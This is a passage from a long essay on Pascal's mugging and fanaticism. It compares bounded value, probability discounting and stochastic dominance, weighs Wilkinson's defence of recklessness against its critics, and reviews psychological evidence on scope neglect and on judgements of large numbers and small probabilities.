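The problem arises when the sure rescue is large. If she can save 10 billion lives for certain, she refuses every gamble with an even chance or less, even if it could save 10⁸⁰ people. That may not be so unreasonable, as 10 billion is more than everyone alive today. Her rule is harder to defend in a case from Beckstead and Thomas, where a coin toss decides between a long happy life and a brief misery. In one option, heads brings 10¹⁰ happy years and tails brings an hour of misery. In the other, heads brings 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails brings an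 hour and one second of misery. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, the first option is better by her rule, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years.

The ceiling also makes choices depend on people whom nobody can affect. Suppose that she can save 10 billion people for certain or take an even chance of saving 30 billion. If she counts only these people, the certain rescue is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.375, so she chooses the certain rescue. Now suppose she learns that a trillion people are living good lives in a distant galaxy, and that their lives count towards the same total. The certain rescue then raises the total value by about 0.000097 and the gamble by about 0.000143, so she should gamble, even though both options would do exactly what they would have done before.

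Bounded value doesn't even rule out all strange long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose records show a history as happy as its present, though historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. The citizens can choose an action that modestly benefits everyone alive if the official history is true, or one that benefits only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. If the official history is true, the world's value is already near its upper limit, so the first action adds almost nothing. On a bounded view, the second action may therefore be better, even though it helps only a few people in an unlikely case.

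Some people prefer to explain the refusal by caution about risk instead of a limit on value. This works if caution means a bounded utility function, although the coin toss then comes out the same way. It doesn't work in the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which leaves utilities unchanged and adjusts the weight of each probability. If the weighting squares small probabilities, for example, a chance of 10⁻¹⁶ gets a weight of 10⁻³², and the mugger can make up for this by offering another 10¹⁶ times as much.

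A person may also be unsure whether value has a ceiling. She could treat uncertainty about moral theories like uncertainty about facts, but Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, finds that this method has the same problem with tiny probabilities. Suppose she is 90% sure of the formula above and 10% sure that each life is always worth 10⁻¹⁰. A 10⁻¹⁶ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives is worth almost nothing under the formula, but 10,000 if there is no ceiling. Weighted by her 10% confidence, that 10,000 becomes 1,000, while under the formula, saving everyone who could ever live is worth less than 1. The ceiling protects her only if she is certain of it or handles moral uncertainty in another way, such as acting on the theory she finds most likely.

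### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some threshold as zero, goes back to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. Bradley Monton revived it in 2019 under the name "Nicolausian discounting". With a threshold of one in a billion, Pascal can ignore the mugger's promise without putting an upper limit on the value of happy days.

Monton argues that maximizing expected value is a good policy over a long enough run of similar gambles, because the wins then outweigh the losses, but that people live only once, and nobody lives long enough to expect to win a gamble with a one-in-10-quadrillion chance. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts that this argument has some force when a person is deciding about her own life. He thinks it has less force in morality, where what matters is how well the world goes and countless people are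 making decisions. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want us to maximize expected value consistently over a long series of choices.

However, averaging doesn't help much with the mugger. If eight billion people each took ten gambles a day for 80 years, they would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ gambles. If each gamble had an independent 10⁻¹⁶ chance of winning, the chance that even one would win is only about one in five. The odds are also not independent, because every one of those gambles fails if there are no magic powers from the Seventh Dimension.

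The main difficulty with discounting, which the seat belt example also raised, is deciding what the threshold applies to. If the risk of some catastrophe is 1 in 100 per century, it is roughly 1 in 5 billion per minute, since a century has about 52.6 million minutes. Someone with a threshold of 1 in a billion takes the century's risk seriously but ignores the risk in each minute, and so never has a reason to act now.

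She could reply that the threshold applies to the whole risk, but then it rules out less than its supporters might hope. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has argued that discounting small probabilities does not undermine the case for giving priority to the far future. A 1 in 100 risk of extinction is well above any plausible threshold. One donor changes that risk by only a tiny amount, but if every donor ignored that difference, they would fail to prevent a disaster that they could have prevented together. Someone who wants to reject speculative work on extinction therefore needs a reason other than the size of each person's contribution.

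Outcomes can be divided as easily as time. Beckstead and Thomas point out that an even chance of ten happy years covers a huge number of slightly different ways those years could go, each with a tiny probability. A person who treats each of these as a separate outcome ends up ignoring all of them. Their fix, tail discounting, groups outcomes by value. It sets aside the best outcomes when the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and the worst outcomes when the chance of doing at least that badly is below it. The outcomes set aside are used only to break ties. An ordinary offer of ten happy years then keeps its value however finely one describes it.

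The threshold itself still produces odd results. With tail discounting, a chance of saving 10⁸⁰ people that falls just below the threshold is no better than a chance of saving one person just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by a few trillionths of a percent. The threshold also doesn't protect anyone whose credence is above it, so if it is set at 0.00001, a mugger can still win by finding someone whose credence is 0.000011.

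Nicholas Smith, another defender of discounting, argues that people have limited time and computing power, so a practical rule must tolerate small errors. If they may ignore outcomes of probability zero, they may also ignore outcomes whose probability is close enough to zero. Wilkinson replies that the rule for applying the threshold must then tolerate small errors too, so people may ignore anything below twice the threshold, then three times, and eventually everything. This is a good objection to using tolerance as a general principle, but someone who picks a threshold for convenience, and admits that it is arbitrary, doesn't need that principle.

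### Stochastic dominance

The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes an approach with neither a ceiling nor a threshold. It relies on stochastic dominance, a rule so weak that almost nobody rejects it. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Considered alone, neither saving one life for certain nor taking a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a vast number dominates the other, because the certain rescue is more likely to save at least one person and the gamble is more likely to save a million.

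The comparison changes for someone who cares about the total value in the world, because she has no idea what that total is. It depends on all of history and on any lives on other planets. *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* explains that such extreme uncertainty can make the gamble better "across the board".

Suppose that her uncertainty about everything she can't affect follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails. Let half the probability lie within 10 billion lives of the centre. She can then pick a level of total value and ask how much each option adds to the chance of reaching it:

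- The certain rescue makes a difference only if the total would otherwise have fallen short by less than one life. For a level at the centre of the curve, the probability of this is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.
- The one-in-a-billion gamble makes a difference if the total would have fallen short at all and the gamble succeeds. At the centre, the probability is ½ × 10⁻⁹, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is about 16 times higher.

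If the prize is large enough, the gamble also gives a higher probability of reaching every other level of value, so it stochastically dominates the certain rescue. But with the mugger's probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the gamble adds only 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ to the probability of reaching the centre, about 600,000 times less than the certain rescue adds, so it no longer dominates, however large the prize. Stochastic dominance can therefore require a person to take a moderate long shot without requiring her to take an extreme one.

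The boundary depends on how uncertain she is. Wilkinson reports that for a Cauchy distribution, the result holds if the scale is at least the sure gain divided by the gamble's probability. With a scale of 10 billion lives, the gamble can dominate saving one life for certain down to odds of about one in 10 billion. Tarsney bases his estimate on uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets, and argues that many gambles with odds of at least one in a billion pass the test, and probably some with much longer odds. The result depends on thick tails. With a normal curve, totals below a very low level are mostly just below it, so the certain rescue is more likely than the gamble to raise the total to that level, and neither option dominates.

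The table below applies each rule to the same three choices. The ceiling is given by v(n), the threshold is one in a billion, and the background uncertainty is the Cauchy distribution above.

| Rule | 1 life for certain, or a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10³⁰ | 1 life for certain, or a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion | 10 billion lives for certain, or a 40% chance of a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with no ceiling | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
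| Bounded value | Certainty | Gamble | Certainty |
| Probability discounting | Certainty | Gamble | Gamble |
| Stochastic dominance | No verdict | Gamble | No verdict |
| Common-sense constraint | Certainty, if the odds are a guess | No veto | Unclear |

Stochastic dominance and the constraint complement each other fairly well. Dominance alone would let Pascal pay the mugger, since it neither requires nor forbids extreme gambles, but the constraint can rule this out. A person can also use dominance to check her vetoes. If she is about to reject an option that gives the world a better chance of reaching every level of value, her sense of the absurd is probably wrong. But this check is only as reliable as her estimate of the background, including the number of inhabited planets, which most people have never thought about.

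### Wilkinson's defence of recklessness

Wilkinson uses the same mathematics to argue that people should accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his example, a donor can give $2,000 either to a malaria charity that will certainly save one life or to research that has a tiny chance of enabling infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. He thinks the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. He finds this counterintuitive but argues that the alternatives are worse. He relies on principles weaker than expected value theory because he wants to persuade people who don't already accept that theory.

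Wilkinson begins with a sequence like the devil's, and concedes that some people would rather refuse a swap than accept the final gamble. He then argues that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so if every payoff is, say, ten times larger. Bounded value breaks this principle. Under the formula v(n), an even chance of saving three people is better than saving one for certain, but an even chance of saving 30 billion is worse than saving 10 billion for certain. Probability discounting can keep the principle, but then a difference in probability of a trillionth of a percent near the threshold can matter more than any number of lives. Wilkinson finds both results harder to believe than recklessness.

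Wilkinson's strongest argument involves a Bronze Age civilisation in the Indus Valley. Suppose a donor thinks that saving one life for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number. She also cares about the total value of the world, and is very unsure how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. If her uncertainty is large enough and has the right shape, stochastic dominance requires her to take the gamble. But she could spend years digging until she knew exactly how well life went there. Whatever she learned, she would add the same known amount to both options. Without the uncertainty that favoured the gamble, she would go back to thinking it no better. She knows this before she starts, yet she has to prefer the gamble until she has finished. Wilkinson calls this the Indology Objection and thinks the only sensible way out is to accept that the gamble was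 better all along.

### Replies to Wilkinson

The trouble with the Indology Objection is that reckless theories lead to the same kind of inconsistency. Beckstead and Thomas show this with the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units of utility with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. Each possible payoff adds 1 to the expected utility, and there are infinitely many of them, so the gamble is better than any finite payoff. Suppose a person owns one such gamble and can swap it for an independent but otherwise identical one. Whatever her gamble pays will be finite, so she will wish she had swapped. She knows this in advance, but she has no reason to swap now because the two gambles are equally good.

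Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory allows a gamble like this, unless it violates the more basic principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. The timid theories they consider avoid the problem. Wilkinson's objection therefore doesn't settle the question in favour of recklessness, because a reckless person must also sometimes ignore a preference she knows she will have once she learns more.

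The argument from scale is also weaker against bounded value than it looks. Wilkinson assumes totalism, the view that a world's value is the sum of the value of all the lives in it. On that view, the ten-billionth life adds as much as the first, so a person who cares less about it needs a further reason. But someone who thinks value itself has a ceiling rejects totalism. She agrees that ten times as much value is always ten times as good, but denies that ten times as many lives always contain ten times as much value. She still has to explain why what exists in a distant galaxy should affect whom she saves.

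Ignoring everything that one's choice can't affect, as people ordinarily do, might seem easier. The person deciding between saving one life for certain and taking a gamble would then consider only the difference she makes, and would have no reason to study the Indus Valley. But she may choose an option that makes the world less likely to reach any given level of value. Most people would probably not mind, because they don't think of a decision to save someone as a choice between probability distributions over the whole universe. It is a drawback, though, for anyone whose reason for acting is to make the world as good as possible.

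Recklessness becomes more extreme when infinite payoffs are possible. If a tiny chance of some finite payoff is better than a sure utopia, the same chance of an infinite payoff is better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. They can build a finite utopia or spend their resources looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are reckless, they keep looking forever, because each failure makes them more certain that there is nothing to find, but never completely certain. Wilkinson accepts this kind of conclusion, but many people would take it as proof that one of his premises is wrong.

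Rejecting recklessness does not mean always preferring a sure gain to a tiny chance. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can consistently follow such a rule in full generality. A forum *Summary* of the article states the rule as follows: some sure improvement is better than some small shift in probability from any outcome, however bad, to any other, however good. Suppose the rule favours a sure gain of one life over a one-in-a-million shift. Someone who can save 10 billion people for certain should then accept a trade that saves one extra life whatever happens but adds one in a million to the probability of losing the 10 billion. After a million such trades, she has lost the 10 billion for certain and saved a million people.

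The constraint can avoid this, because common sense doesn't require anyone to make those trades. Giving up a sure good for a tiny and poorly supported chance goes against common sense, but refusing to put 10 billion people at risk for the sake of one does not. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike recklessness should adopt incomplete preferences, in which the sure gain is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the extreme gamble. On his view, Pascal may either keep his wallet or hand it over. Under the constraint, which is stricter, he should keep it, and anyone who uses the constraint needs a separate argument for that.

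Birnbaum (2025), in *Against being fanatical*, compares moral theories to curves drawn through data. A simpler curve is usually better, but only up to a point, and a theory can make an exception for extreme cases if following it there would be too counterintuitive. The common-sense constraint is an exception of this kind, much like the one in Beckstead's mixed strategy.

This explains how a person could reasonably accept the rule without a consistent theory behind it, but it doesn't make her choices more consistent. She still has to refuse one of the devil's excellent swaps, or take them all and end up with almost nothing. Birnbaum's argument also assumes that the intuition against paying the mugger is reliable evidence. If the intuition is just a mistake about large numbers, adding an exception to fit it makes the theory worse.

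## Measured errors in judgements about large numbers and small probabilities

Birnbaum's defence of the constraint assumes that the intuition against paying the mugger is reliable, but psychologists and economists have spent decades measuring errors in intuitions about quantity. The best-known error is scope neglect, in which people's valuations change little when the number of lives or goods at stake changes a lot. People also misjudge large numbers and small probabilities. Some of these findings are well supported, others have failed to replicate, and nearly all concern numbers far smaller than the mugger's.

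### Payments to save birds

The most famous study of scope neglect followed the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989, when the tanker ran aground in Alaska and released about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages for "nonuse" value, which is what wildlife or a stretch of coast is worth to people who never go near it. Economists usually estimate this with contingent valuation surveys, which ask people what they would pay to protect something. Exxon hired economists to find out whether such surveys could be trusted.

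Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, questioned 1,205 shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area. Each shopper read that migratory waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States, and that new regulations could make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting. Each read only one of three versions, in which the netting would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The oil companies would pass on the cost through higher prices. The shoppers then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year.

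| Birds saved each year | Mean offer | Median offer | Mean offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

Individual offers ranged from nothing to $1,550, so differences this small between the means could easily arise by chance. But the answers weren't just noise, because in two of the three versions, people who hunted waterfowl offered significantly more than those who didn't.

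The same team ran a second experiment with 1,607 people, about centres for responding to oil spills. One version described centres that would handle only spills under 50,000 gallons. The other described the same centres plus others for larger spills. When people named their own figure, they offered a mean of $144 for the smaller programme and $95 for the larger one.

Answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. Of the people asked whether they would pay $1,000 a year for oil-spill protection, 34% said yes, but only 3% of those who named their own figure offered that much. This is a reason to be careful with the dollar amounts in all of these surveys.

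Exxon stood to gain from evidence that the surveys were unreliable. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, writes in a foreword to the second edition that the team chose its lines of research without pressure or guidance from the company. Desvousges recalls in his preface that Exxon had sent its economists a list of ideas it wanted them to study, and that the team responded to several. He also says he had expected the survey to pass the bird test easily. The team published its questionnaires and described its exclusions in detail, so readers don't have to rely on anyone's account of the motives.

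The design also has weaknesses unrelated to the funding. The team excluded 29% of the bird answers, including refusals to name a figure, apparent protests against the question, and a few enormous offers. The questionnaire also gave each number of deaths as a share of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl, describing 2,000 birds as "much less than 1 percent", 20,000 as "less than 1 percent" and 200,000 as "about 2 percent". A respondent who paid attention to the percentages saw a small share in every version, and would have had little reason to offer 100 times as much for 200,000 birds as for 2,000.

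The study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. After adjusting for respondents' characteristics, the team estimated mean offers of $59, $59 and $71 with one statistical model and $81, $80 and $123 with another. With the first model, the samples would have had to be at least twice as large for the differences to be significant. The second gave weak evidence that people would pay more for 200,000 birds, but even it implies that they would pay only about 50% more to save 100 times as many birds.

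### The dispute over valuation surveys

A panel that advised the US government on these surveys in 1993 took the bird result seriously. It proposed a scope test to check whether separate groups offer to pay more when a survey describes a larger injury. Economists have argued since then about how often good surveys pass. Defenders of the method blame many of the failures on poor design.

Some evidence supports them. *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species* (2008), a meta-analysis of valuation surveys, found that the size of the change in a species' population significantly affected how much people were willing to pay. Several features of the surveys also had a significant effect, including how often people would have to pay and how the researchers contacted them.

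A survey passes the scope test if people offer more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000 and the difference is statistically significant, even if it is small. If people valued each bird equally, they would offer 100 times as much. Passing the test is therefore evidence that numbers affect people's offers, but the effect may still be far too small.

Household budgets limit how much people can offer. Someone who would pay $80 a year to save 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 to save 200,000 at the same price per bird, and about 12% of the shoppers in the bird study had household incomes below $15,000. They could believe that saving 200,000 birds is 100 times as good and still be unable to offer 100 times as much. Limited budgets explain why the offers don't rise in proportion to the number of birds, but not why they hardly rise at all, since a household that can spare $80 can usually spare $100.

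Boyle raises a different objection, that the usual scope test is harder than anything people do when they shop. A shopper sees a small and a large box of cereal together and decides how much more the large one is worth. People in the bird study saw only one number and had nothing to compare it with. Boyle describes a shift towards choice experiments, in which each person sees several levels of damage and chooses among them. He cites one comparison in which this format produced more sensitivity to scope, but warns that choice experiments may exaggerate how much people would really pay. Ordinary surveys already have this problem, and a review of 28 studies found that hypothetical payments exceeded real ones by a median of 35%.

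### Lives in large and small disasters

Birds may not matter enough to the people in these surveys for them to think hard about the numbers. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues looked for similar errors in judgements about human lives. They call the effect psychophysical numbing, after psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. People notice the difference between one candle and two but not between 100 and 101. For many sensations, the perceived size of a stimulus follows a power function,

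perceived size = k × (actual size)^β,

where k is a constant and β is usually less than one. If β is 0.5, a light must be four times as intense to look twice as bright.

*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers fitted this function to people's impressions of the death tolls of wars and got a β of 0.32. At that value, a war with nine times as many deaths seems only about twice as large. (The paper's figure is about three times, which would require a β of 0.5.) When the researchers presented the same totals as deaths per day, β rose to 0.99, which means people's impressions were almost proportional to the numbers.

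Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues then tested whether the size of a disaster affects the value people place on saving a fixed number of lives in it. They asked 54 economics students to imagine being an official in a small developing country with money for aid. Two of the possible programmes would supply clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera, and each would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme with a programme to repair roads and one to create jobs, but never with the other water programme. They used a scale from −6 to 6, where a positive score favoured the refugees.

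The small camp received an average of 0.45 and the large one −0.20. When asked, nearly all the students correctly said that both programmes would save the same number of people. Even so, 44% said it was better to save the lives in the smaller camp. Another 42% had no preference, and 14% favoured the larger camp.

Some students might have had practical reasons, such as that disease could spread more easily in a crowded camp or that people might riot over a small supply of water. Only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned contagion, and several of those used it as an argument for helping the larger camp. These reasons therefore explain little of the result, unless many students had them in mind and didn't say so.

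In the second study, 162 students at the University of Oregon read eight scenarios about a plane that could purify enough water to keep 1,500 people alive each day. The plane would raise the share of the water need met from 5% to 50% or from 50% to 95% in a small camp, and from 5% to 7% or from 93% to 95% in a large one. The students again judged the aid to be significantly more beneficial in the small camp. In a third study, people said a medical treatment had to save many more lives to deserve a fixed amount of funding when the disease had more potential victims.

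These results fit Beckstead's remark to Muehlhauser that people respond to the proportion of lives saved when they should respond to the number. However, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tried to repeat the first two studies in *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021), and all three of their attempts at the first study failed. People instead valued saving the 4,500 lives more when the camp was larger. FORRT's online record of replications classes the overall outcome as mixed in its entry *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*.

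The reversal is a problem for the theory of numbing, but it doesn't show that the students judged well. If 4,500 lives are worth the same wherever they are saved, people who favour the larger camp are also making a mistake. The direction of the error is uncertain, and a single curve may not be able to describe it.

Other experiments support the idea that proportions matter. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* cites several in which people became less willing to help a fixed number of victims as the total number in need increased. It also reports that compassion levels off quickly as the number of victims grows, and sometimes falls. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) still argues that people go to great lengths to protect a life when it is the only one at risk, but that the same life loses its value when it is one of many in a larger tragedy.

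People's insensitivity to differences between large death tolls may come from their experience with disasters. An article from the British Academy describes a model in which people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most fatal events kill few people, so people have plenty of small tolls for comparison and hardly any large ones. The model predicts that they will be highly sensitive to differences between small tolls and highly insensitive to differences between large ones. It also predicts that sensitivity will vary between countries, because some are more used to mass deaths.

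If this is right, the error should get worse as numbers grow beyond those a person remembers. Suppose someone judges a toll only by its rank among the tolls she remembers. Any toll larger than all of these ranks highest, and so does one a million times larger, so she can't tell the two apart by feel.

### A million on the way to a billion

People may also undervalue large numbers because they don't grasp how large the numbers are. Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013), in *Estimating Large Numbers*, studied this by asking adult Americans to mark numbers on a line. The task needs no moral judgement, so it separates a poor sense of number from a lack of concern.

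If a one-metre line ran from a thousand at the left end to a billion at the right, a million would belong about one millimetre from the left, because a billion is a thousand million. About half the participants placed numbers roughly where they belong. Nearly all the others put a million about halfway along.

The people who put a million near the middle of the line spaced the numbers evenly within each half, so that 500,000 would go at about 25 centimetres and 500 million at about 75. They seemed to treat "thousand", "million" and "billion" as equal steps, like one, two and three. A person who does this can still know that a million is smaller than a billion, and can compare 200 million with 400 million correctly, but she misjudges the size of the step from one number word to the next.

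Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* puts the share of people who used this pattern at about 35%, but notes that the exact share is uncertain because the findings come from two experiments with samples that weren't very large. Placing a number on a line also requires people to judge a proportion of the line's length, so it isn't a pure measure of how they understand the number. Still, performance on the task seems to reflect something useful, because in later experiments people who did well at it also made better estimates of countries' populations, regardless of how much they knew about the countries.

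Number sense gets worse as the range grows. Children of about 11 can accurately place numbers on a line from zero to 100,000, but half of adults have trouble with a line that reaches a billion. A similar error could arise in Yudkowsky's version of the mugging. Anyone who treats "million" and "billion" as equal steps might do the same with 3↑↑↑3 and 3↑↑↑↑3, which differ on the page by a single arrow, though Landy and his colleagues didn't test this.

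### Small probabilities

The mugging also depends on how people treat a tiny chance, and they err in more than one direction. The standard account is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between gambles. As *Exaggerated Risk* summarises it, people give too much weight in their decisions to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones.

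Kahneman and Tversky asked 72 people to choose between a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 and a sure gain of 5. The two options have the same expected value, but 72% chose the gamble. With losses in place of gains, 83% preferred to lose 5 for certain. In both cases, people gave the small chance too much weight, which would help to explain why the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

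In 1992 they fitted a formula to the choices of 25 graduate students. The weight that a person gives to a gain with probability p is

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ at about 0.61. A chance of 1% then has a weight of about 5.5%, and an even chance has a weight of about 42%. None of the gambles involved a probability below 1%, so the shape of the curve below that point is an extrapolation. If it did extend to Pascal's credence of 10⁻¹⁶, the weight would be about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, nearly two million times the true probability. That bias would make the mugger's offer *more* attractive.

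In other experiments, people ignored small probabilities altogether. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes laboratory studies of insurance and warranties in which many participants bid nothing for cover against an unlikely loss, apparently because they considered the chance too small to be worth insuring against. Many residents of places where the government might store nuclear waste also dismissed the risk as negligible. These people informally did what Monton's rule of probability discounting recommends, although nobody had given them a threshold.

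Whether people exaggerate or ignore a small chance depends partly on how they learn about it. The gambles behind prospect theory came with written odds. *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive* (2016) used a simulation in which people chose repeatedly between a safe area and a risky one with rare but large penalties. As its title indicates, people who repeatedly received summaries of past outcomes gave the rare events too little weight. Someone facing a mugger has learned about his offer from a description but about strangers' promises from experience, so it is hard to predict whether she would exaggerate or ignore the small chance.

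People may also focus on how bad an outcome is and pay little attention to how likely it is, if the outcome is vivid and frightening. Sunstein and Zeckhauser call this probability neglect in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*. For example, people may drive instead of flying, which increases their risk, or keep their children at home on Halloween because of extremely rare reports of razor blades in sweets. Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens to kill a great many people, is more likely to have this effect than Bostrom's, who promises extra happy days.

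A small probability also means very little to people on its own. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant and tested whether they could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities. The most useful context was a set of comparisons with other situations of known probability, such as fatal car accidents, which let people draw on their own sense of risk.

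This finding explains a good deal about Pascal's mugging. One in a million is easier to judge next to the chance of dying on a 100-mile drive without a seat belt, and one in 10 million next to the chance that a single vote in a close state decides the election. Nothing in ordinary life compares to one in 10 quadrillion, so when Bostrom's Pascal chooses that figure over one in 10 trillion, he has no feeling for the difference.

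### Human extinction and population size

The studies with stakes closest to those of the thought experiments ask people about the future of humanity. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted a question from Derek Parfit, asking people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

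Parfit thought the difference between a partial catastrophe and extinction was much greater than the difference between no catastrophe and a partial one. His reason was that the survivors of a partial catastrophe could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. Only 23% of participants in the basic version of the study agreed with him about which difference was greater. Across the studies, which included 2,507 people from Britain and the United States, participants wanted to prevent extinction but didn't generally regard it as uniquely bad.

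The other versions of the question suggest that people were thinking mainly about the immediate deaths and leaving the future out of the comparison, which is a different mistake from scope neglect, or failing to appreciate the future's size. If only the immediate deaths count, the first difference is greater, since killing 80% of humanity causes four times as many deaths as killing the remaining 20%. The share who found the second difference greater rose to 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, to 50% when the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when the survivors would go on to create a much better world.

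Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of future people is bad, and an experiment can't settle that, so the answer people give may not be a mistake. But the results show that people's answers are unstable, since a reminder of about one sentence can double the share who give the other answer.

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, studied how 4,374 participants compared populations of different sizes. Given two populations with the same average happiness, participants preferred the larger one, which had more total happiness. But they also cared about the average, and when the average and the total favoured different populations, their preferences fell between the two. They gave more weight to suffering than to an equal amount of happiness.

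People's preferences also moved towards the total when the researchers asked them to think carefully instead of relying on intuition. This matters for the constraint because people's immediate and considered judgements about vast populations may differ. The result doesn't show that people would keep moving towards the total as the numbers grew without limit.

### How the errors change with size and comparison

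Scope neglect occurs even with numbers people can picture, such as a crowd of 2,000 or a stadium of 20,000. The shoppers in Atlanta valued 2,000 birds and 20,000 birds about equally. People in the laboratory overweighted chances of 1 in 1,000. These errors affect ordinary decisions about charity and insurance, so staying away from thought experiments isn't enough to avoid them.

Other errors grow with the numbers, most clearly when people place numbers on a number line. The error also grows when perceived size follows a power function. With an exponent (β) of 0.32, a thousandfold increase in deaths feels ninefold, and a millionfold increase feels 83-fold. The British Academy article's model implies a still worse failure once the numbers exceed anything in memory. The pattern is less clear for small probabilities, because people may exaggerate a chance or treat it as zero.

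People often judge large numbers and small probabilities better when they can compare them with others. They respond more to the extent of damage when they can see several levels of it, and they can judge the risk of a chemical plant better alongside familiar risks. Converting the deaths in a war to deaths per day made people's impressions nearly proportional to the numbers. But comparison doesn't always correct the error. The students who said outright that it was better to save 4,500 people in the smaller camp did so just after confirming that both programmes would save the same number.

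All of this evidence stops far short of the numbers in the thought experiments:

| Study | Most extreme number that people judged |
|---|---|
| Desvousges and colleagues | 200,000 birds |
| Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues | 4,500 lives saved in a camp of 250,000 |
| Landy and colleagues | 1 trillion |
| Schubert, Caviola and Faber | Everyone alive, with no figure for future people |
| Kahneman and Tversky (1979) | A chance of 1 in 1,000 |

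Bostrom's mugger promises 10¹⁸ happy days, a million times the largest number in the table, a trillion. On a one-metre line from zero to 10¹⁸, a trillion would lie a thousandth of a millimetre from the left end. Pascal's credence of 10⁻¹⁶ is 10 trillion times smaller than the 1 in 1,000 chance that Kahneman and Tversky tested. Yudkowsky's 3↑↑↑↑3 is so large that its ratio to any tested number can't be written out in ordinary digits.

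Extending the curves cannot close that gap. Suppose a person valued happy days by the power function for war deaths and weighted probabilities by the 1992 formula. She would refuse Bostrom's mugger if he promised 10¹⁸ happy days, because the promise would be worth only about a ten-thousandth of the wallet to her, but she would hand the wallet over for 10³¹ days, because neither curve levels off. Few people would probably behave like this, which suggests that at least one of the curves stops applying at some point, or that people refuse for reasons unrelated to either.

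None of these experiments can show whether people refuse a Pascal's mugging because they are insensitive to the size of the payoff or because they distrust the mugger, since none of them presented one. The shoppers and students had little reason to doubt that netting would save birds or that clean water would save refugees, whereas a person who hears the mugger's offer has to decide whether to believe him. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the size of the promise and the evidence for it independently, and asking each participant how likely the promise was to be kept. If people refused just as often when the evidence was good, insensitivity to the payoff would explain their refusal more plausibly than distrust.

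## Whether these errors discredit the refusal to pay

People made these mistakes with numbers that were tiny beside the mugger's promise. This suggests a debunking argument, which is an argument that an intuition has a cause unconnected with its truth and so counts for little as evidence. Applied to Pascal's mugging, it goes like this:

1. People cannot represent vast numbers well enough to judge them by feel.
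2. The intuition that Pascal should keep his wallet depends on this failure. If he could feel how much 10¹⁸ happy days were worth, paying would not seem absurd to him.
3. The intuition is therefore weak evidence that he should keep his wallet.

Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that Pascal should pay. He would lose one reason for refusing, but he might also distrust the calculation in favor of paying.

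### Large populations and small harms

Philosophers developed the argument for other cases. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), John Broome argues that we need theory for very large numbers because nobody can intuitively grasp, say, tens of billions of people. He compares morality to building bridges. People once judged by eye whether a log would hold, and long experience with wood and stone made their judgement reliable. When they began to cross broad rivers with steel and concrete, they had to calculate, and the cables of a suspension bridge still look too thin to hold it up. Broome thinks our moral intuitions come from dealing with a few people at a time, so they are only a starting point for decisions that affect millions.

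Broome also points out that nothing exposes a mistake in moral theory the way a collapsed bridge exposes an engineer's mistake. He takes this as a reason to build the theory with great care. It also makes his analogy less useful to the mugger. People trust thin cables partly because bridges with thin cables have stayed up, and there is no similar record for gambles with odds of one in 10 quadrillion.

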